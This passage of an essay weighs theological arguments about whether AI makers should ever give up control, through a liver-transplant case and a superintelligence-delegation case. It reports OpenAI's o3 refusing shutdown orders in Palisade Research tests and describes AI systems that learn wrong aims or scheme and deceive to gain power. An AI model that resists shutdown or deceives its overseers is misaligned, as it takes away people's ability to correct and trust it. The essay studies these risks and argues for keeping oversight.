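Moltmann's God can lift the self-restriction, but people who hand control to a system more capable than themselves might never get it back. Makers who faithfully imitated Moltmann's God would therefore delegate only what they could take back. Jonas's God gave up power irreversibly, but Jonas holds that people must not take such a gamble.

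### If God never had control

All of this assumes a God who could have kept control. The God of process theism never had it, and so cannot set an example of giving it up. Basinger (1986) argues in *Human Coercion* that God's inability to coerce does not show that people should avoid everyday coercion, such as carrying a protesting child to bed. He compares this to his own inability to feed all the starving people in the world, from which it does not follow that he would disapprove if someone else could.

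He then asks whether the process God would use force if it were possible, and argues that either answer causes trouble.

- If God would still refuse, because persuasion is always better, it is hard to see why people may ever use force. Yet John Cobb, Schubert Ogden and Hartshorne all say they sometimes may, and Cobb defended limited violence against the dictatorship in Nicaragua.
- If God would use force, then persuasion is not always best, and God's inability is a misfortune. People have a useful power that God lacks.

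The second answer supports keeping an off switch, and it fits process theologians' criticisms of other views. David Griffin asked why a God able to intervene did not give Hitler a heart attack, which would have taken a split second. Anyone who thinks God should have done that can hardly tell engineers to give up the means of stopping a dangerous machine. According to *Persuasive and Coercive Power in Process Metaphysics* (Barnhart, 1973), the nontheists Peter Hare and Edward Madden had earlier pressed process theists on this, insisting that some coercive power is "morally required".

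The first answer would give makers a reason to prefer persuasion, though still no reason to hand anything over. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a method that resembles persuasion. It would give an AI a constructed worldview, called Simulation Theology, so that the AI had its own reasons to protect humanity even where supervision is weak. But Whitehead's God offers an aim that a creature can decline, and engineers who instil a belief to make a machine safe are not offering it that choice.

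Oord's essential kenosis leads to much the same conclusion as process theism, since on his view God never had controlling power to give up. He objects to voluntary kenosis on the grounds that a loving God who could prevent evil would do so. The same objection applies to human makers, because they often can prevent it.

### A transplant authority decides

Suppose a national transplant authority has an AI that matches donated livers with patients. In trials, patients gained more years of life from its choices than from the doctors'. The authority is considering whether to give the AI the final say. Once a liver has been transplanted, it can't go to someone else, and the patient who was passed over may die.

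| Version of the argument | Final say for the AI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary kenosis, read as handing over control | Supports it in form, but its conditions fail | The system gains no freedom, and the patients bear the risk |
| Process theism | Silent on God's example; Griffin's reasoning counts against it | God had no control to hand over, but those able to stop a horror should |
| Essential kenosis | Silent on God's example; Oord's reasoning counts against it | God did not choose to let go, and love prevents the evil it can |
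| Ellul's non-power | Forbids it while the effects are uncertain | The authority should decline a power it could use |
| AI as a servant (Vodičar) | Forbids it, but allows advice | A tool should not have the last word |

The best reason for giving the AI the final say is that its choices may save lives. That reason has nothing to do with self-limitation, since even a vain authority that cared only about its statistics could give it. The power is also not the authority's to give up, because the authority holds it on behalf of patients and donors, who might reasonably ask for someone who can hear an appeal before the operation.

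It could withdraw the AI's final say next year, though it could not recover the livers already allocated. A defender of voluntary kenosis could argue from the fact that the delegation is reversible, even though each decision is not. But withdrawal would become harder as the doctors who used to choose retired or got out of practice.

Ellul's answer is harder to accept here than in his own examples. Jesus declined to save his own life, but an authority that rejected a better method on principle would risk the lives of people on a waiting list. If further trials removed the uncertainty, Rognon's practical rule would no longer apply, and the authority would have to decide on other grounds. Vodičar's position is easier to accept. Doctors could follow the AI's advice nearly every time and still overrule it when they had information it lacked, though they would sometimes be wrong to do so.

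### Letting go by stages

A defender of the analogy can accept these verdicts and reply that self-limitation never meant abandonment. *Divine Kenotic Creativity* rejects the idea of divine withdrawal and cites Augustine's view that all nature would collapse if God stopped supporting it for a moment. *The Psychology of Tzimtzum* says that Jewish mystics saw creation as a process of empowerment, in which each generation receives something from the one before. Makers who imitated such a God would stay involved and give an AI more freedom as it became able to use that freedom well, as parents do with children. They would also limit themselves. For instance, the transplant authority could publish its rules and keep to them even when a minister's friend needed a liver, as the God of *Divine Kenotic Creativity* keeps to the laws of nature.

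This is a good reply, and it makes the analogy much less risky but also less informative. Parents extend a child's freedom because they have watched the child and know roughly how children grow up. Developers would need comparable evidence about an AI, and theology cannot supply it. An engineer with no religious belief could adopt the same policy of testing a system, trusting it a little further and keeping the means to stop it.

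The analogy does add a view about the purpose of control. An engineer concerned only with safety has no reason to loosen a restriction that works and has no drawbacks. A kenotic maker would value the independence of a creature capable of freedom for its own sake, and would want to grant it once that was safe. This difference has no practical effect while AI systems are only tools. If one ever became a self, makers who held the kenotic view would have to say what evidence would persuade them to give up control.

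## What these writers say about losing control of AI

The makers of an AI can decide whether to give up control of it only while they still have that control. Four questions show how fully a writer addresses the danger of losing control.

1. Does the writer discuss AI acting against its makers' intentions?
2. Does the writer say how that could happen?
3. Does the writer offer a remedy aimed at it?
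4. Does the writer say when people should withhold power from AI?

The third answer depends heavily on the second, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. A law against piracy, for example, will not stop an autopilot from steering towards a harbour the captain entered by mistake.

### Delio on the fear of annihilation

In her spring 2026 essay for the Center for Christogenesis, Delio writes that the fear of AI conquering people's minds, replacing their bodies and annihilating them is understandable but "misplaced". She traces this fear to a medieval picture of the human being, in which technology lies outside what is properly human. People who hold that picture will naturally see AI as an invader, but Delio sees it as an extension of life.

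This may explain why AI feels alien to some people, but things that aren't alien can also be dangerous. The immune system, for example, is part of the body, and it can kill a person in a severe allergic reaction.

Delio sounds less certain later in the same essay. She writes that AI is evolving exponentially "with or without us", and asks whether people can catch their breath as they chase it or whether human extinction is inevitable. Instead of answering directly, she turns to Teilhard and concludes that the question is how people might direct their "machinic lives" towards greater love, not whether they can halt AI. But if AI develops the same way with or without people, they cannot direct it towards love either, and if they can direct it, they can also choose to stop some kinds of AI.

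She lists lost jobs, misinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and the power of a few large corporations as dangers, but not AI that acts against its makers. She asks for ethical, legal and political work on all the dangers she lists.

In *Why AI Feels Like Grief* (July 2026), Delio calls AI a mirror and denies that it is primarily a technological or economic problem, "or even a safety problem". When people ask whether AI will deceive and exploit them, she thinks they are seeing what they have done to one another and to the Earth, reflected by a system that learned its values from them.

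This is the closest she comes to explaining how AI could go wrong, and it is partly right. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deceit. But developers also train models by rewarding some answers over others, and if a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one, a model can learn to mislead without copying anyone.

Delio's main evidence for the mirror is that people respond to AI with grief. She argues that nobody grieves over a mere competitor, so they must be mourning an idea of themselves. She may be right about the grief, but its source has no bearing on how the machine will behave. A patient who dreads a scan because it brings back a parent's death may still have a tumour. Delio grants that her reading does not cancel the "ordinary fears", which she lists as misuse, concentrated power and ecological harm. Loss of control is missing from this list too.

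She does describe a catastrophe of her own, in which people stop asking what it means to be human because they have become like machines themselves. That would be a real loss, but it could happen even if AI systems obeyed every instruction.

She takes the same view in interviews. She told Sounds True that people are already destroying themselves and do not need AI for that, though AI will speed it up. On AI Church Toolkit, a podcast for church leaders, she said she does not believe that AI is out to get anyone: "AI is not the problem. We are the problem." She also complained that there are no ethics or public policies around AI. That was an exaggeration, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, but it shows that she wants rules.

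Delio's diagnosis that people are the problem is true in the sense that people build the machines. But the remedy depends on what they got wrong. An engineer who means well but describes a goal badly needs better methods, whereas someone has to stop a dictator who describes his goal perfectly. Delio does not distinguish between these cases.

### Wiener's demand

Of these writers, Delio comes closest to the engineering problem of keeping control of AI. In her "corpse" essay, which Anglican Down Under quotes, she says people should stay in an "error-correcting relationship" with AI and make sure that its purposes are, in Wiener's phrase, the ones they really desire.

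In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the published version of a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Those who believed this assumed that people could always step in and change a machine's course. Wiener thought that learning machines had already made this assumption false.

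He begins by arguing that people may be able to understand everything a machine does, given enough time, but the machine may finish before they do. Similarly, a driver who understands his car well can still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly.

An off switch is not enough either, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because they do not feel where their limbs are. His example is the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity. The owner could stop it at any time, but by the time he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him.

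Wiener then says that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives exactly that sum from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

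Wiener therefore describes two safeguards. People can correct a machine while it runs, or they can get its purpose right beforehand. The less they are able to correct it, the more they depend on having given it the right purpose. Delio asks for both safeguards in one sentence but does not mention this relationship between them. In the passages that Anglican Down Under reproduces, she does not say how people would discover an AI's error, or what they should do about a system too fast to correct.

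Delio's spring essay draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who took part with Wiener in the early meetings on cybernetics. Bateson thought that people who reason in the form "I want X" overlook the larger circuits to which X belongs, as the owner of the bottle factory does when he wants bottles and forgets the market for them. Delio uses Bateson to criticise universities and Western habits of thought. If she had also applied his idea to machines, she could have explained how an AI with a narrow goal can do great harm without malice, and without reflecting anybody's shadow.

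### The webinar of June 2025

Herzfeld has said more than Delio about machines that people cannot interfere with. In a webinar with Delio, which the Council on Foreign Relations released as a podcast on 17 June 2025, Herzfeld began by discussing war. She argued that AI speeds up warfare and that people use it to rationalise mass killing after the fact, though its defenders had promised precision. She contrasted the views of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks autonomous weapons will fight more justly because they feel no anger, and Robert Latiff, a retired American general who expects them to fight less justly.

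According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, she herself fears that war will move too fast for people to stay in the decision-making loop. She expects an "accountability gap" to follow. Once a machine makes the decision, it is harder to insist that a human is responsible, and nobody can hold the machine to account.

Herzfeld had already made the point about speed to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, where she applied it to cyberattacks and the stock market crash of 2008. Bad mortgage lending explains that crash better than fast computers do. The "flash crash" of May 2010 is a better example for her argument, because automated trading helped send American share prices plunging, and they largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded by making exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. The pauses gave people time to look at what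 the machines were doing, time that Wiener thought they would lack.

Herzfeld describes the condition in Wiener's argument but does not quote his demand, while Delio quotes only the demand. The weapons Herzfeld describes do what their makers built them to do, but too quickly for a commander to change course. Because they do not disobey anyone, she only partly answers the first of the four questions.

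Herzfeld proposes keeping humans in the loop and calls on religious leaders to speak about AI "often and loudly". But an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Her rule could probably survive a war only if both sides had accepted it beforehand and each could check that the other was following it.

She also asked, "alignment with whose values?" She contrasted the Vatican's values with those of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and wanted AI aligned more with "our values" than with its creators' values. This is a good question, because an AI that perfectly obeys a cruel government is aligned but still dangerous. It is also harder to answer than she allowed, because religions are backing regimes already at war with one another, as audience member Azza Karam pointed out.

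Asking whose values should prevail also assumes that engineers can align an AI with whatever values they are given, which they cannot yet do reliably. Even people who disagree about which values an AI should have need engineers to solve this problem.

Delio called the kind of warfare Herzfeld described "disturbing and frightening". She said that technological development "really does need to slow down", because people cannot cope with its pace, and asked how to slow it. Her answer was that policymakers should use contemplative practice to centre themselves before making decisions, so that they might notice the people they were leaving out. That could improve their decisions, but it slows down the policymakers and not the technology companies. Delio later concluded that limiting technology is not the way forward, which makes it even harder to see what would slow the companies.

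Near the end Curtis Baxter, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggested that AI calls for another Asilomar. At that conference, held in California in 1975, biologists agreed on rules for experiments that combine the DNA of different species. They had already stopped the experiments that worried them most, and they resumed work under containment rules matched to the estimated danger. Delio proposed a body like the World Parliament of Religions with technology as its main subject. Such a body might lead to a similar pause, but Delio did not ask for one.

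### Herzfeld on superintelligence

Herzfeld does not expect a machine to outthink its makers and escape their control. Ted Peters quotes several of her recent statements in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*. In 2025 she wrote that computers as versatile as the human brain are unlikely "for many, many years, if ever". In a 2024 chapter on AI and the end of the world, she wrote that computers have no consciousness, emotions or will of their own, and won't have them soon. She concludes that people should think of AI as a tool. Peters reports that she does not fear AI becoming a Frankenstein's monster that wipes out humanity.

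Herzfeld's forecast is the weaker part of her argument, because AI has advanced quickly since she made it. The claim about will could be correct and still give no reassurance, because a system can do harm without a will if it has a goal and the means to pursue it effectively. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner this way. Herzfeld's own remarks about war describe tools that people can't control, so calling AI a tool describes its purpose but doesn't establish that anyone can stop it.

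John Slattery, who worked with Herzfeld on the Vatican group's book, described a slower danger in the Commonweal interview. People hand over part of a decision, in teaching or in military targeting, and notice only when they remember that they used to make it themselves. This can happen without AI being superintelligent or disobedient. It fits Herzfeld's view of AI better than a rebellion would, and it may be harder to resist because no single step looks like giving up control.

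### Ted Peters and the sorcerer's apprentice

Peters, a Lutheran pastor and theologian, has addressed loss of control more directly than either woman, though he has changed his emphasis. In Patheos' *AI Warning* (2023), he explains that he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". But he concludes in the same piece that people should fear human malice, not AI's. He proposes law as the remedy because he regards it as the only way to curb sin.

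Peters then retells Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell he cannot stop and nearly drowns. In the poem the master comes home in time, but Peters warns that no master sorcerer will come to anyone's aid now. This is a striking warning from a pastor, and it resembles the midrash in which God tells people that nobody will repair the world after them.

Peters illustrates his warning with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, but the apprentice is not malicious. He wants help carrying water and does not know the word that stops the broom. This is the very danger that Peters has just told readers not to focus on. Wiener had already used the tale to illustrate this kind of accident, and added that a boy who had to search his master's library for the right spell might drown before he found it.

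By November 2025, in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*, Peters was giving equal weight to the danger of a superintelligence that makes humanity extinct and the danger of bad actors who use AI to dominate the world. He reports that OpenAI's model o3 refused orders to shut down in tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, and he wonders whether an ego might be emerging. A simpler explanation is that a system rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid anything that would prevent it from finishing, including a shutdown. This could happen without an ego, so finding no sign of one would not rule out the danger.

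Peters also explains how an AI could come to act against its makers, which the other theologians here hardly attempt. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, he distinguishes outer alignment, which requires engineers to choose a reward that captures what people want, from inner alignment, which requires the trained system to pursue that aim even in new situations.

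A cleaning robot can illustrate both. If its makers reward it whenever its camera sees no dirt, it may learn to sweep the dirt under the carpet, which is a failure of outer alignment. If they instead reward it only when a room is actually clean, but all the dirt in the training rooms happens to be brown, it may learn to remove brown things and throw away the owner's brown shoes in a new house. In this second case the reward was right, but the robot learned the wrong aim from it. Peters also mentions a worse possibility, in which a system with its own aims schemes and deceives people to gain power.

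Peters then infers that a system which orients itself in this way becomes morally responsible. That does not follow, as the robot with the shoes shows. The inference leads him to ask whether people who forced a superintelligence into alignment would be enslaving it, and he fears that such mastery would be wrong. Wiener had also compared machines with slaves, but he doubted that mastery over such a machine would last. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought that nobody can have both completely. He imagined that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master.

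Peters gives two answers to the fourth question. In May 2025 he co-signed a letter from evangelical and other Christian leaders to President Trump, which he quotes in Patheos. The signatories want the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, with powerful AI tools but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". It may be hard to get one without the other, because developers can build a tool and an autonomous agent from the same model. In the journal article, published two months later, Peters gives more weight to his worry about never discovering machine selves. The letter's priority is better, because people who wait can still look for a machine self once they know how to control what they build.

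### Benanti's conditions

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan like Delio, advises the Vatican on AI. Of the four writers, he gives the clearest answer on when to withhold power. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He would not allow anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably, and the public clearly consents.

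Either condition could be met without the other, since scientists might agree that a system was safe while most people still did not want it, or the public might want a system that scientists could not control. Benanti does not say how broad the scientific consensus must be or who would measure it. A company in a hurry could find some experts who agreed with it, so there would need to be a procedure for deciding whether a consensus existed.

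He also says AI must never make lethal decisions or take away a person's liberty, whether in war, the courts or medicine. Under that rule, the transplant authority could not give its AI the final say, however good the results. He wants binding treaties and independent oversight to enforce these limits. Those measures would provide the agreement between rivals that Herzfeld's human in the loop needs. He also asks scientists and civil society to "break the spell of technological inevitability". Delio's remark that AI is evolving with or without us is an example of this belief in inevitability.

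Benanti says little about how control might fail. He complains that technologists hide behind the "black box" complexity of their inventions, but does not explain why a system might come to resist correction. He distinguishes people from machines by the soul, and says that no algorithm can have "the breath of life". One reader objected in a comment that nobody knows what souls do, so lacking one doesn't limit what an AI might be able to do. The reader is right, but the objection doesn't weaken Benanti's conditions, because a machine that can do the same damage needs containing just as much whether or not it has a soul.

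### The answers side by side

The same questions apply to Jonas and Rosen, and the table lists their answers alongside the other writers' answers. Leo's call to "disarm" AI also belongs under the fourth question. Segall has focused on how computers affect people's idea of themselves.

| Writer | Does AI act against its makers? | How could it happen? | What remedy? | When to withhold power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
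| Delio | Raises the fear and sets it aside | AI reflects human faults | Love, contemplation and error correction, in general terms | Gives no clear point |
| Herzfeld | In part; fears weapons too fast to direct | Machines outpace human decisions | Humans in the loop | Where people would lose their place in the loop, above all in war |
| Peters | Yes | Badly chosen rewards, wrongly learned aims, scheming | Law and limits on autonomous machines | When nobody knows how to control them, though he worries about what the limits would hide |
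| Benanti | Yes, briefly | Hardly says | Treaties, red lines and independent oversight | Until scientists agree and the public consents; always for lethal decisions |
| Jonas | No; wrote before modern AI | Speaks of technology's vast and irreversible effects | Restraint | When humanity's existence is at stake |
| Rosen | Yes, through the golem | Hardly says | Shutting it down | People must keep control at all times |

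Most of these writers more readily say that people should keep control of AI than explain how they might lose it. Peters is the exception, and he also worries most about the downsides of keeping control. Neither he nor Benanti bases his argument on a God who persuades or withdraws.

### Handing decisions to a superintelligence

To test these answers, suppose an AI company has built a system that makes better decisions than people in nearly every field. Some of the company's employees propose that governments permanently hand their decisions over to it.

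Suppose also that the company's chief executive rejects the proposal. He would let an AI complete a task by itself, such as driving a car, but would not let it govern society.

The four questions are mainly about losing control by accident, while the employees want to give it up deliberately. But people who hand decisions to a system they cannot overrule will find out, when it first makes a serious mistake, that they have lost control.

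Benanti answers most directly, because he explicitly condemns over-delegating critical decisions. He would reject the employees' proposal. He might also have trouble with the chief executive's car, because a car that must brake or swerve can make a lethal decision in a fraction of a second. Unless he distinguishes a decision to kill from a decision that carries a risk of death, his rule forbids self-driving cars, even if they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

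Herzfeld's remarks show that the chief executive's distinction between governing and completing a task also has a gap. A missile defence system completes a task and governs nobody, yet a mistake could start a war before anyone had read the first alert. The size of the job is therefore a poor guide to how closely people need to supervise it. Wiener's test is whether people can still step in before the harm is irreversible, and by that test the missile system would need close supervision.

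Peters's concern for machine selves would not support the employees' view either. Even if a superintelligence deserved freedom, it would not necessarily deserve authority over everyone else.

Delio offers no rule for deciding such a case. A test of greater love or unity would not settle it, because each side could claim to pass. She is more useful in explaining why people would want to hand over power. She told Sounds True that people who have not come to terms with their own darkness look for a controlling God to guide them, and she thinks AI can easily take on that role. If she is right, the wish to be ruled by a superior mind is partly religious, and evidence that the mind makes mistakes may not be enough to end it.

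### Whether meaning has to come first

Delio and Herzfeld could reply that they write about meaning and relationships because people have to choose an aim before anyone can build it into a machine. Wiener's demand that machines be given the purpose people really desire supports them, since engineers cannot meet it until people know what that purpose is. The man in "The Monkey's Paw" got exactly what he asked for, but he would have been better off with a clearer idea of what he cared about. Religious traditions have long experience with people who want the wrong things.

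This is a good defence of their subject. It also suggests a sensible division of labour, in which theologians help people examine their aims and engineers work out how to build machines that follow those aims.

But people can be clear about their aim and still fail to build it into a machine. The cleaning robot's owner knew she wanted to keep her shoes, and its makers had chosen the right reward. The failure arose in training, and reflecting on the good life would not have revealed it. Religious writers don't have to solve that problem, but those who tell readers that their fear is misplaced should have a reason to think somebody will.

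The defence also assumes there is time to agree on the purpose of human life. People have argued about it for thousands of years, and companies are not waiting for them to agree. The writer for OLA Ireland was somewhat uneasy that conversations like Delio's take place "at altitude", with a long view and in language that most of the world does not recognise.

People don't have to agree about meaning before they limit a danger. The Christian leaders who wrote to President Trump have very different views of the world from the signatories of a 2025 statement on superintelligence, who include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to Patheos, both groups oppose building superintelligent machines that nobody knows how to control. Benanti's two conditions are almost the same as those in the 2025 statement.

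Delio's view of the person gives her another reason to care about keeping control of AI. She said on AI Church Toolkit that what is most precious to people today may shift over the next fifty years. If so, nobody can be sure which purposes people will really desire by then, and it would be reckless to fix today's purposes in a system that later generations could not correct. Someone who believes that human nature is finished might take that risk once the right values had been found, but on Delio's account people will still be finding them.
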